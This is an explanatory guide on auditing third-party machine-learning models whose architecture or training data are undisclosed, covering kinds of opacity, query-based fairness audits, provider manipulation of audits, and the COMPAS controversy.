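# Auditing a third-party model when its training data and architecture are undisclosed

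## What makes a model opaque to an outside auditor

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer has worked out from examples. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read x-rays. In a third-party audit, someone who neither built nor operates the model assesses it against stated criteria, which may come from a law against discrimination or from the contract under which a hospital bought the software. The outside auditor depends on the developer for most of the facts about how the model was made, and developers often withhold them. If the auditor cannot trace how the model turns inputs into outputs, for whatever reason, the model is a black box to that auditor.

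A credit score small enough to work out on paper has all the parts that an auditor asks about. Suppose a bank computes

$$z = 0.8\,m + 2.0\,u - 0.1\,y$$

where $m$ is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years, $u$ is the share of the applicant's credit limit in use, and $y$ is the length of the credit history in years. The bank refuses everyone whose $z$ is above 1. An applicant with one missed payment, half the limit in use and six years of history scores 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.2, and gets no loan.

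The architecture of this model is the form of its calculation, which multiplies each of three inputs by a fixed number and adds the results. Those fixed numbers, 0.8, 2.0 and −0.1, are the weights, also called parameters or, in a formula like this one, coefficients. A fitting procedure calculated them from the training data, which are records of past borrowers, including who repaid.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has the same parts on a far larger scale. It takes in text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its architecture is a neural network. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes such a network as a series of layers, with an input layer, an output layer, and one or many "hidden" layers in between. The model's billions of weights are mostly the strengths of the connections between layers. Its training data are an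 enormous body of text, much of it from the web.

Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the basic form of the system, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the value of any particular weight. The architecture fixes only a model class, the set of all models the developer could have produced. Which member of that class results depends on the training data and on the procedure that fits the weights to them.

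### Complexity, secrecy and expertise

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, a proprietary model, or a model that is both. If a model is opaque because of nondisclosure, an assessor can resolve this by getting the missing facts, which others hold or could hold. Having all the facts doesn't remove opacity that comes from complexity.

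Rudin uses deep neural networks as her example of complexity. She cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, which is enough to follow a model with three coefficients but not one with three billion. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats this kind of opacity as intrinsic to the mathematics of large models, not merely a product of secrecy or poor documentation.

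Nondisclosure differs slightly from Rudin's "proprietary" because it depends on who has the information, whatever the model's legal status. A company can own a model and still show all of it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A university group with no trade secret to protect can publish a formula but never release the data, which leaves the auditor without information the audit needs.

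In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which come from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which machine-learning algorithms operate (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the third kind "cognitive mismatch", because the algorithm optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and human reasoning does not work that way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) compares Burrell with Rudin and points out that secrecy and scale correspond to Rudin's pair. Burrell adds the reader's lack of expertise. The credit score above is opaque to an applicant who never learned what a coefficient is, even if the bank printed it on the application form.

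An auditor who lacks technical expertise can usually hire a statistician, but expertise has limits. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that a person competent to understand a system in principle may fail in practice, because it has so many connections and weights that going through them all is infeasible. There is therefore no sharp line between Burrell's technical illiteracy and her opacity of scale. Training does not, however, give an auditor access to the bank's records.

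*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, matches a response to each of the three forms of opacity. It recommends whatever partial disclosure is still possible for complexity, expert interpretation for a gap in literacy, and, for secrecy, asking whether the reason for withholding holds up. Its main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 contested a denial, and appeals reversed roughly nine in ten of the denials that were contested. The company had both figures and could have released them without exposing any code.

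Cofone concludes that the system was never too complex to evaluate. That is right about its results, although patients who appeal may well have the strongest cases, so the nine-in-ten reversal rate on appeal can't be taken as the error rate for all denials. But a reversal rate shows only that something is wrong, not where in the model the problem lies. Locating the problem requires knowing how the model arrives at its predictions, and the model's complexity may still make that hard to learn.

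Zednik treats opacity as relative to the person examining a model, so no system is opaque in itself. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to an agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain an output.

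Zednik uses a loan-risk system, much like a credit score, to show that people in different roles need to know different things about a model. A bank teller has to know that the date of birth is entered with the year first, and a back-office employee has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Engineers need to know the internal variables because their job is to change them. Zednik classes auditors and regulators as examiners. An examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk.

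In Zednik's terms, the teller asks *what* the system does, and the examiner asks *why* it does it. A why-question is about how the system's behaviour matches some regularity in the environment where it learned or the one where it now operates. Answering it can mean "looking out" at that environment rather than inside the system. If Zednik is right, undisclosed training data hinder an auditor more than almost anyone else who deals with the model.

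Rudin and Burrell agree that secrecy and complexity are separate problems, and Zednik's account has room for both, since an agent may lack a relevant fact because someone hides it or because nobody could understand it. They disagree about whether opacity belongs to the model or the person examining it. Rudin's "any human" makes complexity a property of the function, while Burrell's technical illiteracy is a property of the reader. Zednik always treats opacity as a relation between the two that depends on the person's purpose, so the same formula can be transparent to the employee who applies it and opaque to the examiner who wants to know why it deducts 0.8 for a missed payment. Zednik's account is the most useful for planning an audit because it requires the auditor to decide what the audit is meant to find out. But it also makes nearly everything opaque to somebody, so Rudin's blunter classification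 is more helpful for deciding what to demand from a developer.

### Simple or complex, disclosed or undisclosed

Complexity and nondisclosure give four combinations, and there is a real model for each.

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | The CORELS rule list for predicting re-arrest: three if-then rules, with public code and data | COMPAS, a re-arrest risk score in use in US courts, which would be interpretable if published, as Rudin reads its documentation |
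| **Complex** | The chest x-ray network of Zech and colleagues, as seen by the researchers who trained it | GPT-4, for which OpenAI withheld the size, the architectural details and the make-up of the training data |

CORELS is a learning algorithm that searches for short lists of rules. The list that Rudin prints predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can apply the list in seconds and can also see why it has these rules, because the criterion for choosing them is public. The algorithm minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty per rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

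The x-ray network was opaque only because it was complex. Zech and colleagues had built it themselves and had their own images, but they still had to find out what the network had learned. They noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the x-rays, which marks the type of equipment, not the condition of the patient's lungs. Rudin believes that an interpretable model would have made the flaw impossible to miss.

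The table also shows what happens when only one of the two obstacles is removed. If a court forced OpenAI to disclose everything about GPT-4, the auditor would move one cell to the left and have a very large set of numbers that nobody can follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* lists forced disclosure as the remedy for proprietary opacity, and for a model like COMPAS it would be a complete remedy. Moving up within a column, to a simpler model, does not reduce secrecy. If a bank replaces a secret neural network with a secret three-coefficient formula, its own staff can understand the model more easily, but the auditor learns nothing.

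In practice, secrecy and complexity are not quite independent. Rudin observes that outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a proprietary model that is too sparse, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated. Secrecy can also hide how complex a model is. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter, a company whose proprietary machine-learning model rated the air as good when several other models rated it dangerously bad. Outsiders cannot tell whether that model was simple or complex, and Rudin says we will never find out how it could have been so wrong.

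### What a missing architecture hides

An auditor who doesn't know a model's architecture does not know which inputs affect its output. A bank's application form may ask twenty questions when the bank's formula uses only three of the answers, and only someone who has seen the formula knows that the applicant's postcode is not one of them.

The auditor does not know how the inputs combine, either. In the formula above, each missed payment adds 0.8 to every applicant's score. Another model might add 0.8 for people over 30 and 1.6 for younger ones, or add nothing until the third missed payment. Anyone who knows some algebra could read any of these small models if they had it. Rudin makes the same point using the opposite case, a model that is complicated but not proprietary, where outsiders at least know the variables and the form and so can try to analyse the model part by part.

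An outside auditor cannot be sure what inputs a language model received. The company that runs a chatbot may put its own instructions before the user's question, add text from a web search, or send easy questions to a smaller model. An auditor who sees only the question and the answer cannot tell which of these affected the answer, and may attribute to the model's weights something that the surrounding software caused.

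### What missing training data hide

Now suppose the bank publishes the formula but withholds the borrowers' records. The auditor can compute every score and work out every trade-off (one missed payment weighs as much as eight years of history), but still cannot determine three things.

One open question is why the weights have the values they do. Rudin notes that when inputs are correlated, even ordinary least-squares fitting can yield very different models that perform equally well. In the credit score example, suppose the bank's past borrowers used about a quarter of their limit for each missed payment, so that people who had missed none used almost none of their limit and people who had missed two used about half. On such data, the weights 0.8 and 2.0 for $m$ and $u$ give practically the same scores as 0.3 and 4.0, because 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.25 and 0.3 + 4.0 × 0.25 both come to 1.3 per missed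 payment. But for an applicant who doesn't fit this pattern, with no missed payments, half the limit in use and five years of history, the published weights give 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a loan, while the alternative weights give 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a refusal.

The records would show that the data hardly favoured one pair over the other, and that the outcome for this applicant depended on a detail of the fitting. An auditor with only the formula sees a coefficient of 2.0 and cannot tell whether thousands of cases determined that value or whether it could as easily have been 4.0.

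The auditor also cannot tell which populations the training data represent well or poorly. Cofone says any buyer of such a system should ask about this and about how the developer assembled the data. The bank may have drawn its records from one region, or from years of low unemployment. It may have counted a loan as bad after one late month or only after a year. Unless it once lent to people at random, its records can show repayment only for applicants whom some earlier procedure had accepted. The auditor cannot recognise any of this from the three coefficients.

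Undisclosed training data also makes it harder to tell where a model is likely to fail. Rudin warns that a model may be making predictions for cases very unlike anything in its training database. A formula gives no signal when this happens. An applicant with forty years of history gets a deduction of 4.0, enough to cancel five missed payments. If no borrower in the records had more than fifteen years of history, nothing supports that deduction, but the formula still applies it. The x-ray network has the same problem, and there it is harder to see. Rudin adds that a medical model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital changes its equipment. An auditor who knew which machines had produced the training images would know where to look first.

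### Does nondisclosure make any model a black box?

Undisclosed training data and undisclosed architecture have different effects, so the common claim that either can turn any model into a black box needs some qualification.

Doboszewski and Elder report a distinction that the computer scientist Anders Søgaard made for deep networks. Inference-opacity concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input. Training-opacity concerns why its parameters took the values they did, given the training data. The distinction also applies to the credit score. If the bank hides the form of the model along with the numbers, both kinds of opacity are present, however small the formula is. If the bank publishes the formula and hides the data, only training-opacity remains. Anyone can then work out the output by hand, so the model is not a black box in the ordinary sense, but its origin and the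 range over which it is valid are still hidden.

So the claim is true of hidden architecture but overstated for hidden data. How overstated it is depends on how widely one defines opacity. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) define a black box by what the observer does not know about its inner mechanisms, so the published formula would not count as one. But they also count unknown or partly known input data as a source of opacity, and they suggest that complexity may be a separate issue. An examiner in Zednik's sense, who asks why-questions, has reason to prefer the wider definition.

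Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists in astronomy can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, so long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. An auditor can make the same argument where such checks exist. A lender has only some of them. The bank eventually learns which of its customers repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and those people matter most in a discrimination audit.

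Open-weight language models are a large-scale version of the published formula. Their developers release the weights and architecture for anyone to download, but many of them say little about the training text. An auditor can in principle reproduce every step from question to answer, but each word takes billions of multiplications, so the model is complex in a way the three-coefficient formula was not. The auditor also cannot tell from the weights alone which languages or professions the training text covered thinly, or whether it included the developer's test questions.

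The developer may not know all of this either. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 200,000 years to read a corpus of ten trillion words, so developers know their web text largely through the filters they applied and the samples they looked at. An auditor who asks what is in the data may get an honest "we are not sure". But the developer has the files and can search them for a given document in an afternoon or so, while the outsider cannot. It therefore makes sense to define nondisclosure by facts that others hold *or could hold*. Even if a web-scale dataset were fully disclosed, the auditor would still have to search it for answers.

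### A black box and black-box access

"Black box" can describe either a model or an auditor's access to it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) defines a black box as a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable by humans, so the term covers both nondisclosure and complexity. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, uses the term for a model when researchers can only submit inputs and see outputs, without access to the architecture or weights. "Black-box access" is a clearer name for this second usage. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and experiment on the weights and internal computations, while outside-the-box access provides facts about how people made and used the model, such as its training data and documentation.

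An auditor's access to a model is separate from how understandable the model is. An auditor with white-box access to a large language model can inspect its billions of weights but still can't follow how they produce an output. Conversely, an auditor may have only black-box access to a model that others can readily understand. If a court's software ran the CORELS list behind a web form, an auditor restricted to that form could look up the three rules in Rudin's article, provided the auditor had been told that the software used them.

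Some outsiders lack even black-box access. Rudin points out that researchers may be unable to query a proprietary model, including one that is not complicated.

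## Why undisclosed form makes even a simple model a black box

If a bank reveals the form of its credit formula and hides only the coefficients, an auditor can soon estimate them by submitting test cases. If the bank also hides the form, the auditor may still be unable to rule out gross discrimination after many more test cases, even if the hidden model is a one-line rule.

### Two hundred loan applicants

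Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a bank, and an auditor wants to know the gap between the two groups' approval rates. The auditor may submit any applicant's file and see whether the bank's model approves it. The auditor submits 20 files from each group, and the model approves 10 from each, so the measured gap is zero.

If the auditor knows nothing about the model's form, these 40 answers don't constrain the other 160. The model may approve all 80 of the remaining women and refuse all 80 of the remaining men. Then 90 women and 10 men get loans, a gap of +80 points. It may also do the reverse, which gives a gap of −80, and gaps in between are possible too.

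Now suppose the bank discloses that the model approves everyone whose income is above a single cutoff, but not where the cutoff is. Suppose also that no two applicants have the same income. The auditor sorts the 200 files by income, which leaves 201 places where the cutoff could fall: below everyone, above everyone, or in one of the 199 spaces between neighbours. The auditor then submits a file from the middle. If the model approves it, everyone with a higher income would also be approved, so the cutoff lies in the lower half. If the model refuses it, the cutoff lies in the upper half. Each query roughly halves the number of possible positions, so eight queries are enough to reduce 201 to one. The auditor then knows the model's decision for all 200 applicants and can calculate the gap exactly.

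An auditor who can tolerate a small error may stop sooner. After five queries at most seven positions remain, so at most six applicants are still in doubt, and the possible values of the gap span at most six points. When the form was unknown, the span was still 160 points after 40 queries.

The bank's model may be the same whether or not the auditor knows it uses an income cutoff. An auditor who doesn't know can still sort the files by income, submit the same eight, and get answers that fit a cutoff perfectly. But those answers also fit a model that applies the cutoff to these eight people and uses postcode for everyone else, so the model's simplicity only helps an auditor who knows about it.

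The same thing happens with more than one input. The credit score from the previous section refuses anyone for whom 0.8 × missed payments + 2.0 × share of limit in use − 0.1 × years of history comes to more than 1. Suppose the bank discloses that it adds up these three inputs, each times a fixed number, and hides the numbers. The auditor can invent applicants. One with two missed payments and none of the limit in use gets a refusal with five years of history and a loan with six. With three missed payments, the switch comes between 13 and 14 years, so a missed payment costs about eight years of history. An applicant with no missed payments and no history gets a loan with 50% of the limit in use and a refusal with 51%. Finding each switch by halving takes six or seven queries, so about 20 answers give the trade-offs roughly, and a few more will sharpen them. (This does require that the bank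 accept fictitious applicants.)

### The set of models that fit the answers

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal framework. A regulator sends queries to a company's model $h$ and knows only the model class $\mathcal{H}$ that it comes from. Once the regulator has submitted a set of cases $S$, the models still in contention are the members of the class that agree with every answer so far:

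$$\mathcal{H}(h,S)=\{h'\in\mathcal{H} : h'(x)=h(x)\ \text{for every } x\in S\}$$

In the income example, at most seven models are consistent with the answers after five queries. If any model is possible, $2^{160}$ models are still consistent after 40 queries, one for each possible combination of answers on the other 160 files.

Let $\mu$ be the measure under audit, here the approval rate of one group minus that of the other, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity. The spread of the remaining models on this measure is the largest difference between any two of them:

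$$\operatorname{diam}_{\mu}\mathcal{H}(h,S)=\max_{h',\,h''\in\mathcal{H}(h,S)}|\mu(h')-\mu(h'')|$$

For the 200 applicants and a model of unknown form, the spread is 1.6, or 160 points.

Yan and Zhang worry about models that the company isn't using because the company may change its model after the audit, for instance to make more money. If the new model gives the same answers on $S$ as the old one, the regulator can't detect the change by resubmitting the same files. Yan and Zhang therefore want an audit whose result stays correct whichever of the remaining models the company moves to.

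Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, write the goal as two requirements, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\epsilon$ is the error that the auditor will accept:

$$\text{fidelity:}\quad |\mu(h,S)-\mu(h,\mathcal{X})|<\epsilon$$

$$\text{manipulation-proofness:}\quad \operatorname{diam}_{\mu}\mathcal{H}(h,S)<\epsilon$$

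Fidelity means that the gap in the sample is close to the gap in the whole population. Manipulation-proofness means that no model consistent with the answers has a very different gap. If the bank in the example treats both groups alike, the 40 answers meet fidelity perfectly, but the gaps of the models consistent with them still span 160 points.

Yan and Zhang show that manipulation-proofness can require far more queries than fidelity. In their example, the model refuses everyone in one group and may treat the $n$ members of the other group in any way, and the auditor accepts an error of 25 percentage points. The number of random queries needed to achieve fidelity with 90% probability does not depend on $n$. Manipulation-proofness requires querying more than half of the $n$ members, because an unqueried half could still change the group's approval rate by 50 percentage points.

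They also work out the best possible strategy, as a game in which the auditor picks a case and an opponent picks whichever answer leaves the auditor the most work. If $V$ is the set of models still in contention and $V[x,y]$ is the part of it that gives answer $y$ to case $x$, the number of queries the auditor needs is

$$\operatorname{Cost}(V)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \operatorname{diam}_{\mu}V\le 2\epsilon\\[2pt] 1+\min_x\max_y \operatorname{Cost}(V[x,y]) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

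The game ends when the spread is small enough that the auditor can report the midpoint with an error of at most $\epsilon$. This can happen long before the auditor has identified the model. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer queries. But Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating this minimum is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their practical substitute has to fit many candidate models during the audit, and they tried it only with linear models on small datasets.

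The result is more encouraging for linear formulas like the credit score. If the applicants' characteristics follow known bell curves, the number of queries needed to estimate the gap to within an error of $\epsilon$ grows roughly with the number of inputs, or with $1/\epsilon^2$ if that is smaller. For three inputs and an error of one percentage point, that means tens of queries, while plain random sampling needs on the order of 10,000.

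### When no choice of queries helps

Halving worked for the income cutoff because each answer settled many others. Godinot and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a class that contains every possible way of assigning yes and no to the inputs. Their theorem gives the spread that remains after any audit of such a class:

$$\operatorname{diam}_{\mu}\mathcal{H}(h,S)=2-\big(P(X\in S\mid A=1)+P(X\in S\mid A=0)\big)$$

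Each probability is the share of one group that the auditor has queried. If the auditor has queried 20 of the 100 members in each group, the spread is 2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, the same 160 points as before. The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. One extreme model approves all the unseen members of one group and refuses all the unseen members of the other, and a second does the reverse. Both belong to the class because it contains every possible model.

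The right-hand side doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor queries or how the bank answers, so an auditor who plans each query carefully gets exactly the same spread as one who picks applicants at random, as long as both query the same number from each group. The only way to reduce the spread is to query more people. Reducing it to 10 points requires querying 95% of the applicants in each group, so a bank with a million applicants would have to answer 950,000 queries.

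Godinot and colleagues point out that two situations fit this description. In one, the model class has very high capacity, such as a neural network large enough to reproduce any pattern of answers. In the other, the auditor knows nothing useful about the model class and so has to treat every function as possible. Complexity and nondisclosure, the two sources of Rudin's black boxes, therefore have the same effect on this kind of audit. An auditor who doesn't know that a model is just an income cutoff has only the same 160 points to work with as one auditing a network with a billion weights.

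Disclosure helps the auditor only with the cutoff model. If the bank with the cutoff discloses its form, the number of possible models drops from $2^{200}$ to 201. If the bank with the network discloses its architecture, the auditor learns that the model belongs to a class that can still treat 200 applicants in any way, so the spread does not change. Godinot and colleagues write that knowing the class is necessary but not sufficient for an efficient manipulation-proof audit; the class must also be small.

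In Yan and Zhang's analysis, the number of random queries that guarantees manipulation-proofness is at most $\ln|\mathcal{H}|/\epsilon^2$, up to a constant, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of models in the class. The logarithm is about 5.3 for the 201 cutoffs and about 139 for all $2^{200}$ labellings. Knowing that the bank uses a decision tree may therefore help an auditor a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the bank also says how deep the tree can go.

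Between these extremes, Godinot and colleagues analyse a toy class of "dictionaries", which store up to $m$ inputs to approve and refuse everything else. Suppose the bank's model is a list of at most 50 approved names. The auditor has already seen 20 approvals, so at most 30 are left. The gap is +30 if all 30 go to women and −30 if they all go to men, a spread of 60 points. If the list can hold 100 names, the spread is back at 160 points, even though that is only half of the applicants. In their simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 queries, the best possible audit did no better than a random one once the dictionary could store more than 70% of the inputs.

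They extend the theorem to classes that can fit any labelling of a limited number of cases and remain accurate on the rest, as large modern models often can. They conclude that auditors can't beat random sampling there either. This part is less convincing because their lower bound on the spread, as printed, is never above zero if the auditor queries the same share of both groups. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for the 200 applicants.

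### What happens with real model classes

Godinot and colleagues ran experiments on models that companies might actually use. They used a dataset of 395 students, one of 6,172 defendants and an income dataset of 22,268 people. On each, they trained linear models, perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network), decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They tried 500 configurations in total and treated each as a separate model class, because a tree limited to two successive tests is far less flexible than one allowed 128.

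Capacity here means how well a class of models can fit random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Manipulability means the average spread left after a random audit of a tenth of the data. On the student and income data, manipulability rose with capacity to almost 2, the maximum possible. The effect was weaker on the defendant data, where no class had a capacity above 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

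Linear models and perceptrons left hardly any room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. On the dataset of 395 students, however, even these simple models could fit the data well enough to be hard to audit. A model class is small only relative to the number of cases, so disclosing that a model is linear with dozens of inputs may not help much in an audit of a few hundred people.

Configurations that predicted new cases best mostly had low manipulability, though this pattern was again less clear in the student data. A company that chooses its model for accuracy will therefore tend to be easy to audit once it has disclosed the model's class. But a company that wants high manipulability can declare a high-capacity class instead. This reduced accuracy by less than 1% in nearly every combination of model type and dataset, except for trees and linear models on the student data.

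All these figures come from random audits, because nobody can compute the optimal ones. At medium capacity, a better-chosen audit might have left less unresolved than these figures show.

### What random sampling still shows

The theorem applies to models that output yes or no on a finite list of inputs, and to measures that compare the approval rate of people who meet some condition with the rate of those who don't. It also assumes that the company may replace its model after the audit.

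That last assumption matters most. The range from −80 to +80 includes every possibility that the 40 answers don't rule out, however improbable. Suppose the auditor drew the names at random after the model was fixed. If the bank really approved 90 of the 100 women, the chance of finding exactly 10 approvals among the 20 women drawn would be about one in a hundred million. Random sampling therefore still gives a good estimate of average behaviour for a model of any form, even if the auditor doesn't know the architecture, as long as the bank answers honestly and doesn't change the model.

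Without knowing the architecture, the auditor can estimate the average gap but can't be certain about any applicant outside the sample. The estimate also no longer holds if the bank updates its model the following week. When the auditor knew the model was an income cutoff, eight queries were enough to determine the decision for all 200 applicants. Any new cutoff that gave the same eight answers would also give the same answers for the other 192.

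Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this restricts companies too much. If a company may not change its answers on a set of cases that determines the whole model, it can't change the model at all, even when it has good reasons to, such as a volatile market or a much larger customer base. In their version, the auditor doesn't know the class of the original model but does know the class of its intended replacement. The auditor has to find either one replacement with the same gap as the original (weak auditing) or all such replacements (strong auditing).

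The number of cases this takes depends on the capacity of the new class. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the income cutoffs and 200 for the class of all labellings of 200 applicants. Ajarra and Basu define a variant, the SP dimension, which treats labellings that discriminate in the same way as one. For straight-line rules over two inputs and three applicants, this reduces eight labellings to five. They prove that weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the number of samples needed is proportional to that dimension divided by $\epsilon^2$. Classes with infinite VC dimension cannot be audited, but any real model has a finite number of weights, so for a large network the obstacle is the number of samples needed.

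Their experiments replace a logistic regression, which is a linear model, with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the gap is 0.023 for the defendant data and 0.008 for the student data. Both exceed the tolerance of 0.005 that they report meeting elsewhere in the paper. In any case, the auditor still needs to know a model's form, so the company has to disclose it for the next model instead of the current one.

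### Partial knowledge

In practice, auditors usually know something about the model they are auditing. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines an auditor prior as the set of models an auditor can reasonably expect, given what she knows about the task. A prior can come from knowing the model class, or from a set of cases with known correct answers, since a competent model should get most of them right. An auditor can build such a set without knowing the architecture or getting help from the developer.

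A company can cheat during an audit by giving the auditor altered answers while its customers keep getting the real ones. If the company knows the auditor's prior, it can choose answers that look fair and also match what the auditor expects, so the prior gives no protection. Public benchmark data are therefore useless for detecting this kind of cheating, and the auditor has to keep the labelled cases private.

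With private labels, the auditor counts the company's wrong answers and suspects manipulation if there are too many. This works better on easier tasks. In experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, honest models got about 10% to 20% of the answers wrong, and a company could hide enough altered answers among these ordinary errors to conceal a gap of 10 to 20 points between groups. When models had to recognise whether a person was smiling, which they do well, the gap the company could hide shrank to nothing as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. On the other tasks, the company could still hide some of the gap.

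The test also fails completely if the auditor's labels show no gap between the groups, at least in the theoretical model of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues. A company that alters its model's answers to look fair then also moves them closer to the labels, so the model looks more accurate than it is.

An auditor who knows little about a model can also hide which answers will count. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate that in an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, a company needs to alter only two answers to hide one percentage point of unfairness. They propose having the company label a much larger set of cases without learning which ones the auditor will read.

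### COMPAS and the guess about age

COMPAS, the re-arrest score that US courts use, shows what can go wrong when auditors have to guess a model's form. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it takes 137 questionnaire items as input and gives scores from 1 to 10, where 8 and above count as high risk. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces the formula for the violence score from the documentation. The score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and three subscales (history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance). The weights are secret, and so is how the questionnaire answers combine into subscales. Rudin and colleagues call COMPAS complicated because it has so many inputs, so at most its final step is simple.

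In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the risk scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely to have been scored as higher risk as white defendants who did not. ProPublica also fitted a regression to see whether scores still differed by race among people of the same age, sex and criminal history. The coefficient for race was large, and ProPublica concluded that being Black led to a higher score.

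The regression assumed that age has a linear effect, so that an extra year counts for as much at 20 as at 60. The COMPAS documentation supports this assumption, but Rudin and colleagues found evidence against it in the scores. People with only one arrest and no other risk factors should have the lowest raw scores for their age. These lowest scores would lie on a straight line if the formula were linear in age, but they lie on a curve. The researchers estimate that each year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 after 48.

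A wrong assumption about how a score depends on age can make the score seem to depend on race. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, and a straight line fitted to the curved relationship between age and the COMPAS score is too low for the youngest people. A regression that includes race can partly correct this by adding points for being Black, even if COMPAS never uses race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the COMPAS general score, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race. With boosted trees, the typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it, and three other methods showed equally small differences. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

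Their reconstruction is also a guess about the form, although a better-informed one. It assumes that for most ages someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every subscale. They could check this only in part because they had none of the 12 questionnaire items on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. Their methods also predicted the remainder poorly both with and without race, so the small difference between the two results is weak evidence that race and its proxies play no part. The company could settle the matter by publishing the formula.

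ProPublica's finding about error rates needs only the scores and what the defendants did afterwards, so it holds up without knowing the form of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues criticise the finding on the grounds that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by the same definition. That criticism concerns what fairness means and doesn't remove the disparity. The claim about how COMPAS uses race, however, required knowing the model's form, which ProPublica did not.

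COMPAS's undisclosed form also affects the people it scores. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who lost his chance of parole after someone entered his data incorrectly. He found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

Dressel and Farid's *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* compares COMPAS with much simpler ways of predicting re-arrest. They gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants, and the participants were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS. They also found that a linear classifier with just two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin says the three CORELS rules are also about as accurate as COMPAS.

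These comparisons give good reason to doubt that courts need a secret model with 137 inputs, but they don't show how COMPAS works. Two models that are each right 65% of the time can disagree about as many as 70% of defendants if they make their mistakes on different people. Unlike the simpler models, COMPAS may not rely mainly on age and criminal record. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from its scores, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left.

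## Finding out what is disclosed and what can be demanded

The COMPAS documentation supported ProPublica's assumption about age, but the scores contradicted it. To keep track of such assumptions, an auditor can write an inventory before running any tests, listing the facts the audit needs and marking each one as known, stated but unchecked, or withheld.

### The inventory

A fact is known if the auditor has seen the evidence for it, for instance by counting the weights in a file that the developer published. It is stated but unchecked if it comes from a brochure, an email or a model card (a developer's short description of a model). It is withheld if the developer refuses to answer. If the developer says "We don't know", the auditor should record that separately from a refusal, because no contract or court order can produce a fact that nobody has.

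Suppose the bank says it built its credit score from "five years of nationwide lending". The auditor records this as the bank's statement. It omits which five years, and "nationwide" would be true even if 95% of the loans came from one region, so the auditor asks for the number of loans per region and year. If the bank refuses, the auditor records those numbers as withheld, along with the reason the bank gave.

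Each entry also names the audit question that the auditor can't answer without it.

| Item | What to ask for | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | The largest sources, the period they cover, the people and places in them | Which groups does the model know too little about? |
| Filtering | What the developer removed, and by what rule | Did the filter remove one group's records along with the errors? |
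| Labels | Who or what supplied the "right" answers, and how they defined them | Does the model predict what the client thinks it predicts? |
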